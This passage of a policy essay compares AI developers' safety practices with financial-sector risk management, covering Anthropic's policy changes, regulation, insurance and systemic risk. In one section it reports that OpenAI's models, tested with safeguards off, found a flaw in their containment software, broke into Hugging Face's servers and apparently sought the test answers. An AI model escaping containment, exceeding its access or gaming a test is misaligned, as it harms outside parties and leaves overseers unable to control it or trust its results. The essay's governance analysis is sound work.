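Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic added that American politics had turned against regulation and that a single company could not achieve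 some of the security it might eventually need. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet reliably protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable governments.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic faced such a judgement on 10 February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in full that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both the threshold and the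 requirement, though Anthropic had meanwhile addressed the subject in a report on the model's sabotage risks.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, pointing out that the earlier policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. They never thought a pause was likely, and would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

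But Williams and Freund also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted attention and might have pushed governments to act, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high and justifies the release anyway is easier to ignore. They suggest that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

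Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind left themselves room to depart from their safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of safeguards depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. All three companies face the same competitive pressure that discouraged derivatives dealers from demanding more margin.

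Anthropic's policy is therefore still an improvised safeguard, although it is unusually detailed. The board can change it after consulting the trust, and the company issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened the policy, such as one that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews.

### Who can contradict the developer?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust need to approve it only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

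Employees are another possible check. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, promises to protect people who report violations, and lets them complain to someone other than the officer in charge. These rules are useful, but the company writes and enforces them itself.

A dispute over three safety researchers at OpenAI showed how difficult this can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust".

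According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from the material he shared. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

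OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell who is right. A developer needs to protect its secrets, and careless sharing could help a rival or a thief. But an outside evaluator depends on employees to explain what happened, and those employees may say less if they cannot tell which conversations could get them fired. The researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

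Two months earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could bring safety specialists closer to the people building the models, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends the practice of financial firms, which name one person to watch each type of risk and have those people meet regularly as a committee. It also recommends an internal audit team independent of the people it audits, in addition to outside auditors.

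### Scoring the practices

The scores below are judgements, based mainly on Anthropic's documents because those are the most detailed. The scores omit advance funding because these practices are all meant to prevent harm, and none of them pays for harm that occurs.

| Practice | Binds when inconvenient | Independent | Shared across firms | Held in a failure or drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weak |
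| Framework thresholds | Weak | Weak | Partly | Weak |
| Outside evaluation | Weak | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| System cards and risk reports | Partly | Weak | Partly | Partly |
| Tiered access | Partly | Weak | Weak | Partly |
| Monitoring | Partly | Weak | Weak | Partly |
| Incident reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Withdrawal on government orders | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partly |

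Outside evaluation is partly shared among developers because METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic and can apply what it learns at one company to the other. Tiered access is shared less because each developer decides for itself whom to trust, so a user one company rejects can apply to another.

Withdrawal scores best because the June 2026 order came from a government and took effect within days of a launch. But export controls cut off ordinary customers as well as dangerous ones, and a single case does not show that the government would act as quickly or as wisely next time.

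### Did incidents cause the improvements?

Most of these practices existed before the incidents of 2026. Anthropic introduced its thresholds in 2023 and its stricter protections against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025, both times acting on forecasts of what models might soon be able to do. The incidents did lead to METR's investigation and a more cautious risk assessment at Anthropic. The June jailbreak had a more direct effect, since Fable 5 came back with a new classifier.

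The incidents also brought in regulators. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that it also wanted testimony from executives. The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need a new law to act. That power is easier to use against a company that has misled its customers than against one that has honestly described a serious risk.

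The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts this kind of testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the law would cover a model once it is on the market but not some of the most dangerous work done before then.

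### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks for a safety framework, a report on each model and, in many cases, outside evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027.

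| Law | Main duties for large developers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the Commission | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, and protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
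| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion in Europe, but up to $1 million per violation in California. The European law can also keep a model off the market, which would probably worry a leading developer more than a Californian fine.

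All three laws leave developers a lot of freedom to decide what counts as safe enough. SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable, which helps reduce decoupling, the gap between formal rules and actual practice, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework modest. Anthropic describes how it meets its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

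The laws grew partly out of the industry's own practices. Anthropic says its policy and similar ones helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, and Williams and Freund agree that such frameworks were a foundation for regulation. They note that Anthropic's new risk reports resemble the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires and the safety reports under the EU code. These laws probably explain some of the transparency that Anthropic offered in place of its pause commitment, though its reports contain more detail about its reasons for going ahead.

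Rules for the businesses that use AI are less settled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a regulated firm, such as a bank, hands a task to an AI agent. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, while the bank may not know those weaknesses, and another company may have adapted the model in between. Regulators usually hold the bank responsible because they assume it can foresee and control the risks, an assumption that becomes less realistic as agents act more independently. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also give duties to the companies that supplied the AI.

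### How much can other practitioners do?

The first frameworks spread through professional norms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, before any of these laws existed, and some companies later introduced similar classifiers for questions about biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers share information about threats and weaknesses. It resembles ISDA in its early years more than a clearing house, because members exchange knowledge but don't take on one another's losses.

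Companies can also weaken a norm by copying each other. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to drop their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

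The statement may embarrass Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But the signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may not agree on what a safe company would do. They also have no professional body that could suspend a developer or refuse to certify its models.

### Do insurers cover AI harms?

Insurance could secure money for losses in advance, but many insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

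Some specialists do sell insurance, usually after assessing the AI tool. The start-up Armilla, whose policies come from insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers companies against legal claims when a tool performs worse than expected. In an example the *Financial Times* gave in May 2025, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It might not pay if the chatbot caused serious harm while still answering 95% of questions correctly.

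Insurers have good reasons to be careful about covering AI. They can cover car accidents cheaply because one driver's crash does not usually cause another's. But thousands of businesses may rely on the same AI model, so one flaw could lead all of them to claim at once. Insurers also have little experience of such losses, and cannot be sure whether a court would blame the developer, the business that used the model, or both.

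## Which lessons carry over to AI deployment, and where does the comparison fail?

The lessons about preparation carry over best. AI developers can state what their tests cover, protect the budget for risk work, arrange help before an incident and accept joint deadlines. The comparison fails mainly on compensation and recovery. A derivatives loss can be measured in money, and a clearing house can close out the position behind it. But some AI harms can't be reversed by payment, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

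### State what each test covered

Kelp's audits did not cover the setting that let a single verifier release $292 million. Tests of an AI model can leave similar gaps. A developer might test a model as a chatbot and later connect it to customers' email and payment systems. The earlier test would not cover the system people are now using, even though the model has the same name.

To avoid this, a developer could attach a short statement to every test result, giving the model version, the active safeguards, the model's tools and permissions, the type of deployment and the date. The statement would also list the changes that require a new test, such as an extra tool or longer periods of unsupervised work. Customers could then check whether the test covered their own use.

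The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to BillTrack50. The bill went to committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The requirement's scope would depend heavily on the meaning of "substantially modified", because a new tool can make a system more dangerous without changing the model.

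The test environment needs checking too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills, with their safeguards switched off. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the models first found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, and that they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. A statement of scope would have recorded that the safeguards were off, but only a separate test of the containment software could have found the flaw.

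Readers also need to know how much access the testers had. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes scoring each tester's work as

hours × independence × access

Full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1, and access through the public interface has a weight of 0.2. An independent team that spends 1,000 hours on the public interface scores 200. An in-house team with full access and an independence weight of 0.5 reaches the same score in 400 hours. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and people will disagree about them. Publishing hours and access level separately would be useful even without an agreed score.

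### Protect the budget and the reporting line

Aave's main risk manager left in a dispute over money and terms just as Aave was launching a new version. An AI developer's safety staff face similar pressure when a product team wants their time and computing power for a launch. At the start of each year, the developer's board could set a minimum of both for safety work that only the board could lower. The head of risk would report to the board rather than the executive responsible for the launch. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* similarly recommends giving in-house experts independent authority to judge whether a use of AI is appropriate.

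Computing power is a good unit for such a budget because it is scarce and easy to count. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that developers publish their quarterly spending on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for running models. If a developer spends 10% of its computing budget on safety and the total then doubles, the same amount is only 5% of the new total. A fixed percentage would grow with the total, but the developer could meet it by relabelling ordinary product tests as safety work. Someone outside the product teams has to decide what counts as safety work.

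An annual budget can also fall behind a sudden advance. Mehta proposes tightening safety requirements when capabilities across the industry improve quickly and relaxing them when progress slows, as bank regulators can demand more capital during a credit boom. But developers have the most to gain from a quick launch when progress is fast, so they would probably need a supervisor to hold them to the rule.

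### Commit money and people before an incident

SwapClear's members had promised to provide staff and had rehearsed a default before Lehman failed, and their traders started hedging within 25 minutes. After the rsETH theft, DeFi firms had to negotiate a rescue from scratch. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to the DeFi case, because Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time. It asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

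A developer could settle some of these questions in advance by naming the people who may suspend a model at any hour, promising to share logs with anyone its models harm, and setting aside money that it cannot spend on anything else. Mehta proposes standing response groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. A government coordinator would send each report to the right group, which would already have a plan for steps such as cutting off network access. Drills would measure response times.

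INSEAD Knowledge points out that banks must hold enough cash to survive 30 days of crisis, which gives governments time to coordinate. It argues that a serious AI crisis requires a response within one day. Even a day may be too slow, since the thief who stole rsETH had already borrowed against it when Aave froze the market 77 minutes after the theft.

Developers have done less to secure money to cover losses. OpenAI reportedly had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to CSIS, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. A customer that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could therefore recover at most 1% of its loss from OpenAI.

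### Set targets that a supervisor can count

The dealers' commitments of 2005 worked partly because supervisors could count old unconfirmed trades and every dealer had the same deadlines. AI developers and a supervisor could agree on similar targets for the share of deployed systems whose tests cover their current tools, or for how many hours a developer may take to fix a serious flaw after someone reports it. As with the dealers, meeting these targets would show that firms had completed specific work on time, but not that they were taking sensible risks.

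Targets that depend on a firm's own judgement are easier to manipulate. Banks reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their risk models. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, so a bank's own models cannot cut its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta wants AI developers to publish both their own risk estimate and a standard one, which would at least let outsiders see the gap between them.

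It is less clear who would supervise these targets in the United States. Mehta says that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, cannot require incident reports. The European Commission is better placed to supervise them because it can already fine developers and restrict their models.

### Many of the victims would be outsiders

Derivatives dealers had a private reason to make trading safer because each could lose money when another failed. AI developers have less reason to protect people who neither make nor use their models. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company without directly harming the model's developer or user.

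Weil, a law professor, contrasts this with Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. Manufacturers pay for its tests but want them to be rigorous, because the customers who look for its mark are usually the people a faulty product would hurt. A customer buying AI has no such reason to insist on tests for harm to strangers.

The contrast with finance is incomplete. Netting moved losses onto a failed dealer's suppliers and employees, and the 2008 crisis hurt millions of people who had never traded a swap. But in both cases, private safeguards protected the firms that designed them. AI developers will probably adopt the lessons above more readily where an incident would drive away their customers. They are more likely to need a mandate where the victims would be people who have no dealings with them, much as chemical companies needed more pressure to reduce pollution than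 to prevent explosions.

### Some harms have no price

Margin and backstop funds work because money can make good a financial loss. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain how far the same idea can apply to AI agents. Both work in the Federal Reserve system but give only their own views. They adapt a formula that banks use for loan losses:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

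The probability of harm rises with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 9.5% over 100 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 18.1% over 200. Severity depends on how much of the damage the company can undo. If it detects 80% of harmful actions in time and can reverse 90% of those, it avoids 72% of the harm. But if an agent publishes medical records, the company may detect the mistake immediately and still be unable to reverse it.

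A bank holds capital against losses it cannot avoid. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, partly because leaked records, lost money and broken laws have no common unit. Assigning a dollar value to each would conceal a moral judgement. A reserve also cannot make leaked information secret again.

They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. This conclusion depends partly on their assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action, although a person who must approve each payment sometimes could. The practical advice is still good, because a company that never lets an agent delete its backups does not need a fund to cover their loss. The lesson about committing money in advance therefore applies to harms that money can repair. Other harms call for tighter permissions and, in some cases, a decision not to deploy the model.

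### Nobody can recall released weights

A clearing house can hedge and auction a defaulter's swaps. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to suspend a model that runs on its own servers, but by then hospitals or banks may depend on it. Large banks have to prepare "living wills" that explain how to wind them down. Mehta proposes similar plans for retiring a dangerous model. Preparing them would show in advance which services would stop working.

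A developer cannot use such a plan to withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can delete its own copy, but downloaded copies will keep working, and their owners can remove the safeguards. Most precautions therefore have to come before release. A developer should test the model without its safeguards and with powerful tools attached, because other people will try both. It could also run the model on its own servers for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

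The leading AI models otherwise resemble derivatives more than DeFi. A few identifiable companies build them, so a supervisor can call those companies to a meeting, as the New York Fed did with the 14 dealers. Open-weight models are more like DeFi because supervisors may be unable to identify the people who run and alter them. They can be harder to monitor than DeFi, since a model running on a private computer leaves no public record, whereas anyone can inspect a lending protocol's loans on a blockchain.

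Open-weight models resemble DeFi less at release, because a model usually has a known developer that a law can require to test it. Many people also use these models through cloud companies instead of running them at home. A government could regulate those companies, as it can regulate the websites that people use to reach a DeFi protocol.

### Governments compete too

A mandate in one country may favour developers in another. Mehta would follow the Basel Committee's approach of setting minimum standards that each country applies through its own regulators, and thinks an agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help considerably. But the Basel margin standard took nine years to reach the last group of firms, while Mehta measures AI's cycles in weeks to quarters.

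Governments also have stronger reasons to seek an advantage in AI than in clearing swaps. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. One lesson concerns the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries that are behind in AI may be similarly suspicious of limits on capability. They might agree more easily on how quickly to share warnings about a dangerous flaw, because a warning can protect them without keeping them behind.

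### Could markets check the developers?

Tomei and colleagues want to use four kinds of market pressure: insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' own checks. All four would rely on standard disclosures from developers. They value an AI investment as

risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

where E is the expected return, σ is how much the return varies and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Suppose E is $10 million and λ is 0.5. A safeguard that cuts σ from $4 million to $2 million raises the investment's value from $8 million to $9 million, so it is worth buying for anything under $1 million.

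Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula counts only the investor's own gains and losses unless someone adds the harm to outsiders. Market pressure should therefore do more to improve unreliable products than to protect outsiders. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets are sufficient, and they worry that inconsistent disclosures would encourage "safety washing", in which companies look safer without becoming safer.

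Large buyers could apply stronger pressure by setting conditions on their purchases. The US Department of Defense requires its contractors to meet cybersecurity standards. A government could similarly refuse to buy an AI system unless the developer had tested the same version with the same tools. But such rules can shut out small suppliers that cannot afford to comply.

Another proposal is to license private organisations to verify that developers are managing their risks. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use them. A supporter from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Weil replies that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, just as issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid their rating agencies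 before 2008. He would make developers buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims.

The history of cyber insurance is a reason not to expect too much from insurance to make AI safer. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most cyber insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, not its security. They relied on questionnaires, from which they might learn that a company encrypted its data but not that it had done so badly. A company that improved its security could therefore pay the same premium as before. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' caution helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts may be right, since an insurer can require one simple control without being able to assess a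 whole computer system.

Insurers could not cover the largest losses. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer. Weil accepts that a catastrophe would cost more than any private fund could pay. Weil suggests that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, all of them should have to pay a share, as American nuclear companies must after a reactor accident. But the developers would pay only after the loss, when some might be unable to.

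CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would fit AI without major changes. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites. But one faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and it would be hard to decide which losses the model had caused. Finding the companies that should pay would be easier, because there are few frontier developers.

### When many agents share one model

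A fund that can cover ordinary failures may be far too small for a shared one. Suppose 1,000 businesses each use an AI agent with a 1% chance of serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail each year, and a fund that can cover 25 failures will almost always be enough. But if all the agents use the same base model and fail only because of a flaw in it, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 will fail together. The average is still ten failures a year, but when the shared failure happens, the fund can cover only 25 of the 1,000.

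Nagaraj and Lee prove a more general version of this result and recommend limiting dependence on any one model before a failure occurs. Using several models may not be enough, because agents that defer to one another more under stress can still fail together. They give illustrative numerical examples but leave open how to estimate these risks from real deployments.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for linking systemic risk to the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them. A smaller model that runs in hundreds of hospitals could do more damage than a larger one with few users. Developers could tell a supervisory authority which critical services depend on each model, and release updates to a few customers first. A hospital could keep a backup model, preferably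 from another developer.

### Objections to these lessons

People can choose analogies to support what they already believe. *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* argues that writers often choose a comparison for the image it evokes, even when the similarity is shallow. From the history of finance, an opponent of regulation could cite ISDA's master agreement, which dealers wrote without a mandate, while a supporter could cite AIG's near-collapse in 2008. Hatz replies that comparisons can provide useful concepts and warnings even when two fields differ, and that we can learn from finding out why a policy would not transfer.

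That is a good reason to use history for ideas, but it does not prove that any particular idea will work. The case for stating what a test covered is relatively strong because AI developers have already had their own failures in this area. The case for joint targets depends heavily on one programme with 14 dealers, so a supervisor should try them on a small scale first.

Mandates can also concentrate risk. Compulsory clearing made a few clearing houses critical to the financial system. If every AI developer had to use the same test or safety classifier, one flaw could affect them all. Compliance costs might also leave customers with fewer developers to choose from. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling a start-up's compliance costs turns an operating margin of 13% into a loss of 7%. Mehta adds that a government body with detailed reports on dangerous capabilities could use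 them for surveillance or to punish developers that had fallen out of favour.

Legislators can reduce these dangers by reserving the strictest rules for the largest developers, accepting more than one testing method and limiting how officials may use the reports. Central banks can supply cash in a financial panic, but Mehta notes that nobody could provide an equivalent rescue if a misaligned AI system spread. That is a strong reason not to let the whole industry rely on one safeguard.

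Early standards may reward paperwork, as cyber insurers' questionnaires did. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who call the AI Act's duties on systemic risk "risk theatre". Mehta concedes that scores and ratios could create false confidence, and would use drills to test them. Drills are a good answer if they are realistic and a poor result has consequences. For instance, a supervisor could test a developer's response, rather than its written policy, by simulating a break-in without warning and timing how long the developer takes to notice it and suspend the model.

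Waiting for better standards also delays the collection of data on harms. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass one on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff say the government had spent years hoping that insurers would collect the data. They want AI developers to be required to report harms and undergo audits now, even though regulators will make mistakes. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation safety. It would give insurers some of the loss data they lack and help regulators learn which of their early requirements had prevented harm.
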